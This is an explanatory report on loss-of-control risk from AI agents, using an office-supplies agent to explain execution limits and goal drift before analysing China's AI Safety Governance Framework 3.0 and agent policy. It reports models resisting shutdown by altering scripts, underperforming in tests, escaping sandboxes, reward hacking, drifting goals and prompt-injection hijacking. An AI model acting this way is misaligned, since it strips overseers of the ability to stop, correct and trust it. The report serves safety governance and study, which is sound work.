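# Loss-of-control risk from AI agents in national safety frameworks: execution limits and goal drift

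## Loss of control, execution limits and goal drift: what the terms mean

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as code, browsers or payment systems. Unlike a chatbot, which returns an answer and leaves any action to its reader, an agent can take dozens of actions before anyone looks at the first. Governments that write guidance for agents have therefore taken up an older concern, loss of control, which means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it.

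Two related ideas are execution limits and goal drift, though official documents often use different names for them. An execution limit restricts what an agent may do, with which resources, for how long and with whose approval, and something other than the model enforces it. Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure, during operation, from the goal its user set, without anyone instructing it to change. A small office whose manager has an agent that buys supplies can illustrate all of these terms.

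### How an agent works, and where limits fit

The manager writes a goal: keep paper, toner and coffee in stock, buy from approved suppliers, and spend no more than €400 a month. Developers usually place such an instruction in the system prompt, the text a language model receives first. The model then generates a plan. To carry out a step, it writes a tool call, a line of structured text that ordinary software turns into an action, such as an order on a supplier's website. The result also comes back as text, such as a confirmation number, an out-of-stock notice or a whole web page. Software adds this text to the agent's memory, and the model reads the accumulated record before it generates the next step.

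Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a loop of this kind to study trading agents. The system prompt assigned a model the role of portfolio manager at a fictional firm and gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each simulated quarter, the model received new stock prices and called tools to buy and sell shares, while the record it worked from grew past 100,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read text.

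| Stage | The supplies agent | Where a limit can sit | Where the goal can shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The manager writes what to buy, from whom and for how much | Only named staff can change the instruction | Loose wording leaves room for a reading nobody intended |
| Plan | The model lists steps: check stock, compare prices, order | A person approves the plan before the first order | A means, such as collecting discounts, takes the place of the end |
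| Tool call | The model requests twenty reams of paper | Software checks supplier, amount and permission, then passes, blocks or holds the order | An earlier shift first becomes visible here, as an action |
| Result | The supplier's site returns a page of text | A filter screens outside text before the model reads it | Instructions hidden in the page redirect the agent |
| Memory | Software stores orders, messages and notes | Rules fix what the store keeps and for how long | Past behaviour builds up and later steps copy it |
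| Next step | The model continues or stops | A cap on steps, hours or total spending ends the run | Recent entries outweigh the original instruction |

A limit differs from an instruction because it holds whatever the model generates. If the manager writes "never spend more than €400", the model may or may not comply, but a bank card that declines payments beyond €400 enforces the limit. Instructions are weak because agents receive both commands and data as text, whereas conventional software keeps them apart. Perplexity (2026), which runs general-purpose agents, told the US government that agent designs change basic assumptions about this separation, about who holds authority and about how predictably a program will run.

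An agent's action space is the set of tools, systems and data it can reach. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, divide it into affordances and permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities that a system's surroundings offer it, such as a browser on the office network. Permissions are its authorisations to use them, such as the right to pay with the company card. They recommend asking whether the task needs an affordance at all, and then cutting permissions to the minimum, which security engineers call least privilege. The supplies agent, for example, needs accounts with a few shops but no access to the payroll system.

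Other limits apply to when and where an agent acts. An approval checkpoint requires the agent to wait for a person's consent, for example before placing any order above €100. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems, so that a trial order never gets to a real shop. Runtime monitoring checks actions and records while the agent works, and can warn the manager or trigger a stop. All of these limits have drawbacks. For example, a manager who must approve every box of staples gains little from her agent.

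### Loss of control

Definitions of loss of control differ mainly in how bad things must get before the term applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets a high bar, reserving the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition's wording was "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording distinguishes costly recovery from impossible recovery, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on that distinction.

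According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require three factors together. An AI system would need capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. It would also need a propensity to use them that way, either because somebody directed it to or because its goals conflict with what people intended. Finally, people would have to deploy it where it has, or can get, the access to cause harm. The supplies agent, with a few shop logins and a €400 card, has very little such access. With administrator rights over the company's cloud servers, the same model could do things the shop logins don't allow, such as set up new computing resources.

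That analysis concerns active loss of control, in which an AI system's behaviour undermines oversight. In passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their own control weakens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both kinds with one definition.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more broadly, as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that this, read literally, would cover events that already happen, such as when a coding agent wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. They doubt that the drafters meant this, because the code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which implies a significant impact on the whole Union market.

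Experts disagree about how likely the severe scenarios are. Some regard even human extinction as plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates the scenarios as weakly plausible and treats that as sufficient reason to keep monitoring.

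### Apollo Research's three grades

Stix and colleagues tried to define loss of control through cases. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and derived a scale from the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage.

- **Deviation** covers harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily. In one real case a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, and Operator made the purchase without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before irreversible actions. A supplies agent that orders forty office chairs on its own belongs here too, since the manager can send them back.
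- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In a scenario that Stix and colleagues take from Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of the infrastructure behind critical services, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
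- **Strict loss of control** is maximal and permanent, with human extinction as the main case. One of the illustrations that Stix and colleagues give of a catastrophe on this scale is a nuclear winter followed by a prolonged collapse of agriculture; an AI system that set one off would reach this grade.

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which set the threshold for a serious cyberattack on data at $1 billion in losses, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. Eight of the twelve scenarios fall in the bounded grade and four in the strict one. Stix and colleagues conclude that a deviation, which falls below the lower boundary, is not loss of control, though it may be an early warning of it.

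The grades are more useful as a vocabulary than as a measurement. The graph behind them has two axes, severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but the authors used the same damage estimate for both, so the graph can't show cases where the two differ, as they might in practice. The authors also call the boundaries inexact. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, argues for distinguishing the grades because policymakers who conflate them may overreact to minor failures or prepare too little for serious ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* instead uses numbered levels, where corrective measures no longer work at level 5, and predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually.

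### Control as safety engineers see it

The threshold for loss of control is much lower in safety engineering. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) analyzes AI using STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an established theory of accidents, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), its method of hazard analysis. In STAMP, a system has safety constraints, the bounds within which it must operate, and people have lost control once it leaves them, however small the damage. If the office's constraint is €400 a month, spending €401 is a loss of control.

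The analysis is based on a diagram of the control loop. The controller, here the manager, sends commands through actuators, which are a settings page, a stop button and a revised prompt. The commands act on the controlled process, which is the agent together with the shops and accounts it uses. Sensors such as the order log and the card statement give her feedback. The manager chooses her commands using a process model, which is her own picture of how the agent behaves. Barrett and colleagues examine how the presence of an AI system could make each part of the loop fail.

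The controller's rules may be wrong, missing or allowed to lapse. For example, the manager may drop the approval checkpoint after six months without incident, mistaking luck for proof that it was unnecessary. She may also notice a problem but leave the agent running because the office depends on it. Even a careful manager can be misled by a faulty process model. She may believe that the agent looks for good value when training has taught it to pick the item at the top of the page, or she may trust a test on which the agent performed below its real ability.

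A command can reach the actuator late, with errors or not at all. For example, the manager may revoke the card, but the shop's stored payment details keep working until midnight. Barrett and colleagues also consider an AI system that manipulates the authentication check so that a genuine command appears to come from an impostor. If a sensor fails, the manager may see a log that omits subscriptions or that the agent has falsified. Delays also cause harm when the agent places orders in seconds and the manager reads the log only on Fridays. Even a command that reaches the agent intact may have no effect, because the agent is pursuing other goals or because, in another case Barrett and colleagues list, obeying would breach a constraint that the manager has overlooked.

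STPA sorts unsafe commands into four types: a required command that isn't given, a command that causes the hazard, a command given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and a command that lasts too long or ends too soon. Suspending the agent but reinstating it a day too early is an example of the last type.

However, an accident can happen even when every part works. Suppose paper takes five days to arrive. Every morning the agent counts the paper on the shelf, finds it low and orders more, as instructed. The office receives five times the paper it wanted, even though the counts are accurate, every order goes through and the Friday review takes place on schedule.

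In these terms, an execution limit is a command that the manager gives in advance. A card that declines at €400 does not have to wait for the Friday review, which is useful when the agent acts faster than the person. The limit still works only if she chose the right figure and nobody raises it later for convenience. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits because controls tend to decay while nothing goes wrong. Their analysis covers one simple loop, in which a human controls a system in operation, and leaves out interactions among several agents. They do not claim that their list of faults is complete.

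### Goal drift and its look-alikes

Suppose the forty chairs arrive. At least five different causes could have produced the same delivery, and a fix for one may do nothing about another.

It may be goal drift. Arike and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that at first edits only the files it may touch, then gradually strays into forbidden directories. The supplies agent might move from buying paper to desk lamps to chairs as order records and supplier newsletters accumulate over months, with each purchase serving as a precedent for the next. Because the problem lies in the accumulated record, the remedy is to restate the goal, shorten or clear the memory, and compare each month's orders with the original instruction. Comparing them only with the previous month's orders would miss a slow drift. Replacing the model may not fix the problem if the new one inherits the old record. *Inherited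 Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models mostly withstood pressure to drift but often picked up the drift in a weaker agent's history.

In goal hijacking, an outsider changes the agent's goal. For example, a product page might contain hidden text that tells any agent reading it to order forty chairs. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, as an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in data that an agent may read. "Agent Goal Hijack" is the first entry in the security project OWASP's 2026 list of agent risks, which FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reproduces. The defenses are to screen outside text, train the model against such attacks, and keep permissions so narrow that a successful attacker gains little. Hijacking can be hard to distinguish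 from drift. In the trading experiments of Arike and colleagues, the pressure came partly from emails in which stakeholders complained and argued, but this counted as drift because no message directly instructed the model to change its goal.

If a model learns the wrong goal in training, the agent has that goal from its first day of use. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The supplies agent may have trained in simulated offices where every gap in the inventory called for an order, and now it works in an office where forty places are left empty on purpose. Clearing its memory doesn't help, because the fault is in the model. The developer has to retrain the model on more varied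 situations and test it in unfamiliar ones.

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task. If the developer rates the agent by money saved against list prices, the agent can score well by buying forty chairs at 60 per cent off, even if that was not the task. The developer should correct the scoring, and somebody should check the outcome independently of the score. Penalising reward hacking is not always enough. Bengio and colleagues report that it can lead models to produce outputs that evade monitoring.

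Or the agent may have entered 40 instead of 4 by mistake. In that case its goal is intact, and a plausibility check on quantities or a more reliable model is enough to address the problem.

A card with a €400 limit would probably have prevented the chair purchase in every one of these cases, which is why execution limits are attractive. But it would not have removed the cause, and the next purchase might fall under the limit.

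### Four kinds of document

A document called a "framework" may be a binding law, a national standard or voluntary government guidance, and these differ greatly in force. A binding law comes from a legislature or a regulator with rule-making powers, and the state can enforce it. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI models must identify, respond to and report. A national standard sets out technical requirements that a recognised standards body has agreed, and it usually becomes compulsory only when a law or contract refers to it. Voluntary government guidance recommends practices without a penalty for ignoring them, though it may influence what public bodies buy and what later laws contain.

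A company safety framework is an AI developer's own statement of which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks often use capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such documents in 2025. Most of the commitments in them are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own, but a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legal requirements.

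In the office manager's case, a law might determine who pays for the chairs, a standard might specify what the order log has to record, and a government guide might advise her to approve large orders herself. The developer's framework applied earlier, when the company decided which tests the model had to pass before it could be sold. Some documents belong to more than one class. Companies sign the European Union's Code of Practice voluntarily, but they can use it to show that they meet obligations under the AI Act, which is binding.

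## China's AI Safety Governance Framework and its rules for agents

The AI Safety Governance Framework, China's main official document on AI risk, is voluntary guidance from a standards committee, which has issued a new version every September since 2024. The committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), writes many of the country's technical standards for AI. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Version 3.0 of the Framework appeared on 14 September 2026 and is the first with a separate heading for AI agents. Four months earlier, the CAC and two economic departments of the central government had issued a separate policy document on agents, the Implementation Opinions.

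### How the wording on loss of control changed

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, dated 9 September 2024, treats loss of control as a future possibility. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources on its own, copying itself, developing self-awareness and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. A company running an agent in 2024 could do little with this passage because it described no existing system.

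In September 2025, version 2.0 kept the scenario and made it more specific. An AI system's intelligence would first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap, and the system might then acquire resources, replicate and seek power. TC260 also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the principle to threats to human survival and mentioned a possible "AI breaking loose" scenario. In China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who also wrote for the CAC's website, called the shift in aim from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control a "major leap".

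Sheehan and Singer, who study China's AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, point to a new appendix in Version 2.0 on trustworthy AI, which lists human control first. The appendix recommends a human control system at critical stages so that people make the final decision. For extreme situations, TC260 suggested circuit breakers, which cut a system off when it crosses a set limit, and "one-click control". Both act from outside the model, as execution limits do, but TC260 intended them for emergencies rather than an agent's routine operation.

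TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as a present concern. Its preface says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that models already show signs of improving themselves at an accelerating pace. It calls for vigilance about whether this will outrun human foresight and control. The introduction to the list of risks keeps the older warning that AI may even escape human control, and classes this as a "derivative" risk, meaning one that comes from AI's effects on society. Unlike earlier versions, the framework also classes runaway agent behaviour as a "prominent" risk and describes incidents.

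### Principle 1.5 and clause 2.1.1(d)

Principle 1.5 keeps its heading from version 2.0, but its first sentence now concerns agents. The principle calls for stronger prevention of prominent risks such as loss of control over agent behaviour. It also calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always stays under human control. Two months earlier, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping had said in almost the same words that AI should "always remain under human control".

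Principle 1.5 sets a direction and leaves the means to other documents, some of which predate it. TC260 had already published practice guidelines for AI emergency response in September 2025, which classify and grade security incidents. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI, notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks, the dangers specific to the most capable models. Principle 1.1 is somewhat at odds with 1.5. It calls for prompt action against risks to human survival, but also promotes "sandbox" regulation that leaves room for error. A sandbox here is a supervised trial under relaxed rules, not an isolated computing environment.

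Clause 2.1.1(d), "behaviour deviates from expectations", warns that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security protections. The clause also covers models that deceive their testers, hide their real ability or refuse users' instructions. TC260 classes this behaviour as an inherent risk, meaning a defect in the model itself, alongside hallucination and weak safety training. The classification matters for responsibility because a company that merely deploys the model can limit the damage, but only the developer can correct the cause.

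A box below the clause reports three kinds of incident:

- Some models received an instruction to shut down and kept working, for instance by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test, then performed below their ability or concealed what they had done in order to get a better assessment.
- Some exploited weaknesses in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems.

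In the control loop that safety engineers use, an agent that disables a shutdown script breaks the actuator, and one that hides its abilities in a test corrupts the sensor. An agent that breaks out of isolation changes the controlled process, because it now acts on systems nobody assigned to it. TC260 similarly concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can control and interrupt a model and trust its safety tests.

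The box provides little evidence. TC260 attributes the cases to "industry reports" and to "individual models", without naming a developer, a test or a rate, so readers can't tell how often models resist shutdown. The third case closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, though the box names no incident. The problem also affects Chinese models. Reuters reports that in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a testing sandbox of the British AI Security Institute.

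### Four risks of agents, and attacks that nobody ordered

In clause 2.2.1, TC260 moves from models to agents, which it treats as an application of AI. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the new heading in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an item from 央视新闻, the state broadcaster's news service. He said that digital systems used to copy the physical world into a virtual one, but what an agent does in virtual space now affects physical life. For the same reason, robots and other AI systems with bodies have a new heading next to agents.

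The clause lists four risks, each in one sentence. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a lawyers' commentary that predates version 3.0, contains examples that fit these risks well, although it organises the examples around OWASP's list of agent risks.

| Part of clause 2.2.1 | What can go wrong, according to TC260 | An example from Mondaq |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Identity and permissions | Stolen credentials, impersonation or excessive authorisation let an agent use tools and data beyond its authority | An administrator's agent keeps a login key in memory, and an ordinary user gets it to create an unauthorised account |
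| (b) Reasoning and planning | The agent misreads the user's intent, strays from its path or has its goal hijacked | A calendar invitation changes an approval agent's priorities, so that it passes payment requests more readily |
| (c) Tool use | Attackers hijack or poison tools or contaminate their answers, or resources become overloaded | A malicious server poses as a normal email tool and secretly copies messages to an attacker |
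| (d) Memory | Stored memory becomes distorted or contaminated, thieves copy it, or the agent keeps what it should not | An attacker keeps feeding false air fares to a travel agent, which later approves orders at the wrong price |

Planning risk, part (b), comes closest to goal drift. TC260 gives three possible causes: limits in the design of the agent's reasoning, changes in its operating environment, and malicious outside interference. A supplies agent that drifts from paper to lamps to office chairs, with no attacker involved, would presumably count as straying from its path. The clause covers this and hijacking in the same sentence, although the remedies differ. It also doesn't distinguish an agent that adapts sensibly to a changed situation from one that has lost its goal, which a monitoring system would need to do.

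Drift can also involve both (b) and (d). An engineer following TC260's list could look under planning for the inherited drift that Menon and colleagues found, and miss it because it entered through memory.

Three of the four entries are mostly about attackers and careless administrators. The fourth, clause 2.2.3(c) in the part on cybersecurity, describes an attack that requires neither, in which an agent pursuing a legitimate task oversteps the rules, forms the intention to attack by itself and carries the attack out. TC260 writes that in severe cases this could cause a large-scale security incident without any warning. This is because defenders normally watch for hostile groups, known malicious software and suspicious logins, whereas this attack would start from an authorised agent doing its job.

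A second box, attached to this clause, explains how an agent's aberrant reasoning can turn directly into real operations. Developers and users give agents network access and let them run programs and handle files. This becomes dangerous if the constraints on the model's behaviour, the isolation of its sandbox and real-time monitoring are all too weak. In a chatbot, the same reasoning would only produce text. TC260 adds that in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and broken through the limits of test environments. Of the three safeguards it names, isolation and monitoring work from outside the model.

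### Grading risks and managing an agent's life cycle

The protection an agent needs depends on its risk grade. Version 2.0 introduced the grading system, and principle 1.2 of version 3.0 lists three factors: where people use the AI, how intelligent it is, and how widely people use it. Appendix 1 contains the grading principles. According to a second-hand source, the Korean newspaper column *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* in OhmyNews, there are five grades, and each industry is to work out its own detailed rules.

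The same model can therefore receive different grades. An agent that reorders toner for one office would rank low on use and scale, while one that adjusts medication orders across a hospital network would rank high on both. Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks, by contrast, depend on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. Grading by use suits ordinary accidents, because harm usually grows with the importance and size of an application. It may suit the worst case in TC260's first box less well. A model that breaks out of a test environment does not yet have customers or an industry, so its grade depends entirely on how much weight its level of intelligence gets.

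This account of Appendix 2, the "Agentic AI risk management framework", again relies on the Korean column, a second-hand source. The column lists four requirements: each agent has its own identity, it receives only the permissions it needs, a person approves high-risk operations, and when the agent is retired, its credentials are revoked and any processes still running are ended. The column compares these steps to hiring, delegation, sign-off and exit procedures in personnel management.

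If three agents share one login, the manager can't tell from the order log which of them bought the chairs, or suspend one without stopping the other two. Separate identities solve both problems. Least privilege keeps the supplies agent away from payroll even if its goal changes. The retirement step matters when the office replaces its agent but forgets to revoke the old one's access to a supplier's website. A background process may then keep placing a monthly order that nobody supervises, or a thief may find the access key and use it.

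All four steps restrict what an agent can reach or determine who must consent, and none measures whether the agent still pursues the goal it was given. An agent whose goals have drifted can keep its own identity, stay within its permissions and never propose an operation that counts as high-risk.

Little of this was new to companies in September. In Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）*, the lawyers had already advised firms to assign each agent a unique identity and ban shared accounts with high privileges. Their version is more detailed than the list in the Korean column:

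- Permissions should be limited by task, time and context, and an agent must never have more access than the employee it acts for.
- A sub-agent should not automatically inherit everything its parent agent may do.
- Payments, deletions, bulk exports and changes of permission need a second authorisation, or a person should carry them out.
- Firms should sort agents into four levels, from L1, which only reads and summarises documents, to L4, which can make payments, grant credit or alter production systems.

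They also advise firms to check whether human approval works, since employees who trust the machine may click "confirm" mechanically. For monitoring, they suggest counting unusual tool calls, requests beyond an agent's authority, repeated retries and the share of proposals that people reject. A rising rejection rate could be an early sign of drift, because staff would be turning down purchases that no longer match what they asked for. All of this is professional advice that firms don't have to follow.

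### The Implementation Opinions of May 2026

The document those lawyers were commenting on, *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*, is dated 8 May 2026. It has a wider reach in one respect, because the CAC issued it jointly with the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official explaining the background put adoption first, saying that the government wants adoption of agents, smart devices and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027. The same official named privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control" among the risks of agents. TC260 later used the same Chinese phrase for behavioral loss-of-control, *xingwei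 shikong*, in principle 1.5.

The wording of the Opinions strongly suggests that they are not enforceable. In the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the clauses on security and governance mostly begin with verbs such as "research", "explore", "improve" and "encourage". They set no compliance date and no fines. The nearest thing to a sanction is clause 14, on a voluntary scheme in which industry bodies rate companies' conduct and may discipline them within the law. Mondaq's lawyers call the text a policy document, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), on the government's English website, uses the term "implementation guidelines".

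AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that a regulation on AI companions, issued in April by the CAC and four other agencies, took effect on 15 July 2026. That date is sometimes mistakenly given as the day the Opinions took effect. The regulation applies to services offering continuous emotional interaction and expressly excludes productivity assistants.

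In the bilingual text from Sinocism, a newsletter on China, the best-known line in the Opinions is in clause 2, which is about improving the tools for building agents. The line describes how new security tools, such as detectors of abnormal behaviour, should improve the ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper agent behaviour. Reuters wrote that the Opinions "require developers" to get better at this, but the line places no duty on any particular company.

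The sequence is still useful as a description of runtime monitoring. To detect a problem, software has to flag that the supplies agent is ordering furniture at three in the morning. Intervening might mean holding the order until someone reviews it, and blocking means refusing it and suspending the agent. If the order has already gone through, recovery means cancelling it, getting the money back, and repairing the agent's memory so that the purchase doesn't serve as a precedent. Many monitoring schemes stop at blocking, but recovery may be more important for an agent that acts faster than people can react.

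Clause 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions it may make alone. In the office, only the manager might sign a contract with a new supplier, while the agent might need her consent for an order above €100 and might compare paper prices on its own. The Opinions don't specify which decisions belong in each category. Geopolitechs lists the questions that remain for each product, such as whether an agent may delete files, email customers, approve loans or control industrial equipment.

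Under the same clause, users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and the final say over them. This is straightforward when a decision can be reversed, but a final say does little once an agent has sent a confidential file to the wrong person. To give users real authority over irreversible actions, a developer would have to stop agents from taking them autonomously or build in a delay, though the clause does not spell this out.

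Clause 8 lists "loss of operational control" alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities. This grouping suggests that the term means an engineering fault that better permission management and attack detection should prevent, rather than a machine that seeks power. Clause 7 adds built-in rules and behavioural guardrails, and suggests blockchain records so that investigators can verify what an agent did. Clause 10 calls for people and software to jointly review, intercept and block risky behaviour before it becomes a systemic problem.

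Clause 11 could lead to binding requirements for some agents. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide where companies may use agents. They can also require registration, testing and product recalls "in accordance with laws" and security standards. For entertainment and office work, companies assess themselves, and platforms and industry bodies do most of the supervision. A medical agent may therefore face binding requirements from health or cybersecurity law and from standards, while an agent handling office supplies would face hardly any.

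### Standards for agents

Much therefore depends on the standards. In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page study of agent safety, which AI Safety in China summarised. The study is more systematic than the separate warnings that Chinese cybersecurity authorities had issued about OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that had attracted a surge of attention. It covers four agent capabilities (perception, planning, memory and action) and identifies 11 threats, with a countermeasure for each. Most of the threats are near-term problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that cascade between systems. Two of the countermeasures, "behavioral scope and autonomy constraints" and "system intervention mechanisms", relate more closely to loss of control.

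The study proposes eight new standards and prioritizes six of them for the following one to two years. They include standards for security testing, secure connections between agents, cooperation among several agents, and sorting applications by security class. A basic security framework standard is first on the list, and the newsletter's editors expect it to come first. Concordia AI belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, so it is well informed about these plans but also takes part in them.

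None of the eight standards is described as mandatory. The idea of mandatory standards comes from clause 3 of the Implementation Opinions, which supports drafting them in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security but names no particular standard and sets no deadline. TC260's timetable has the priority standards due by spring 2027 or spring 2028, so a mandatory agent standard in force by December 2026 would be well ahead of schedule. The Korean column mentions a finished standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026. In the Chinese numbering system, the prefix GB/Z marks a guidance document, while mandatory national standards use GB alone.

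Past practice suggests that the wait for standards may be short by international comparison. Sheehan and Singer report that within four months of version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed for it. Standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force before version 2.0, and ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. But a standard on stopping runaway agents may not move as fast as the one on labelling. Labelling helps the authorities control information, which Sheehan and Singer consider the core motive of China's binding AI rules so far, and engineers know much better how to label a picture than how to test whether an agent will accept a shutdown.

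### Voluntary guidance as a yardstick

Until such standards exist, version 3.0 has no legal force, but Wen Yuheng told the state broadcaster that it can still influence companies in two ways. Regulators can assess companies against the framework, so a sensible company will assess itself first. Companies that follow it can also expect more trust from customers.

The CAC is likely to have the framework in mind when it visits a company, because it guided the drafting. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the release notice on the state news agency's website, also lists the CAC's own data and technology centre among the drafters. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers version 2.0, argues that after its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not hurry to issue new binding law and instead kept its influence through TC260's yearly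 updates.

In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which also helped draft the framework, described three layers of assessment in which companies test themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Tests should change with the technology and continue throughout a product's life. The framework is the obvious candidate for the standard regulators would use in their spot checks.

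Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said in the same report that regular professional testing urgently needs to catch up in three areas: contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the effectiveness of safety guardrails. The framework's first box describes models that perform differently under test, which makes guardrails harder to inspect. Clauses such as "prevent loss of control" also leave much to an official's judgement. A company can show an inspector that it logs every tool call and can revoke an agent's credentials within a minute, but it's less clear how it could show that the agent's goal has stayed the same.

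The framework is therefore likely to have an uneven effect. Identity, permissions and approvals are easy to inspect, and companies have commercial reasons to want them anyway. The framework shows that regulators know about the behaviour in clause 2.1.1(d), but it sets no test for companies to pass.

### How urgent Chinese experts consider the problem

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, gives loss of control a lower priority than principle 1.5 does. Its 58-page report on AI safety, published in November 2025, ranked risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT rated loss of control over artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI as capable as people across most tasks, "medium-low priority".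 It judged the harm very severe, but thought the likelihood low in the near term and the technology immature. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority because they already happen, though they do less harm. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

Many Chinese experts go further, according to Geopolitechs. They think that scenarios of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, which no agent has in practice, and that people can impose hard constraints through computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms. This is the most direct argument for execution limits in the Chinese debates, and it is convincing for the supplies agent with its €400 card. But it assumes that the limits hold, and four months later TC260's first box described models that disabled a shutdown script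 and broke out of isolation. Those cases don't refute the argument, because a bank's credit ceiling is much harder to tamper with than a script on the same computer as the agent. They show that the strength of a limit depends on whether the agent can reach the mechanism that enforces it.

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, takes the opposing view. He argues that China can't develop AI first and regulate it later, and wants a comprehensive AI law. He proposes following it with further measures, including a "safety valve" that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, under strict criteria to prevent abuse. Zhou is concerned about superintelligent systems that might threaten human survival, and he acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether a comprehensive law is needed.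 Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were not yet right for one, but a senior foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

This disagreement arises partly because "loss of control" is a broad term. CAICT ranked a future catastrophe involving self-aware machines, which is close to what Apollo Research calls strict loss of control. The behaviour described in version 3.0 is mostly what Apollo would call deviation, and TC260 says it has already happened. Someone could accept both judgements, giving low priority to the catastrophe and high priority to agents that ignore a stop command. CAICT's own method would even require this, because it ranks risks partly by likelihood and technological maturity, and both have risen for agents since November 2025.

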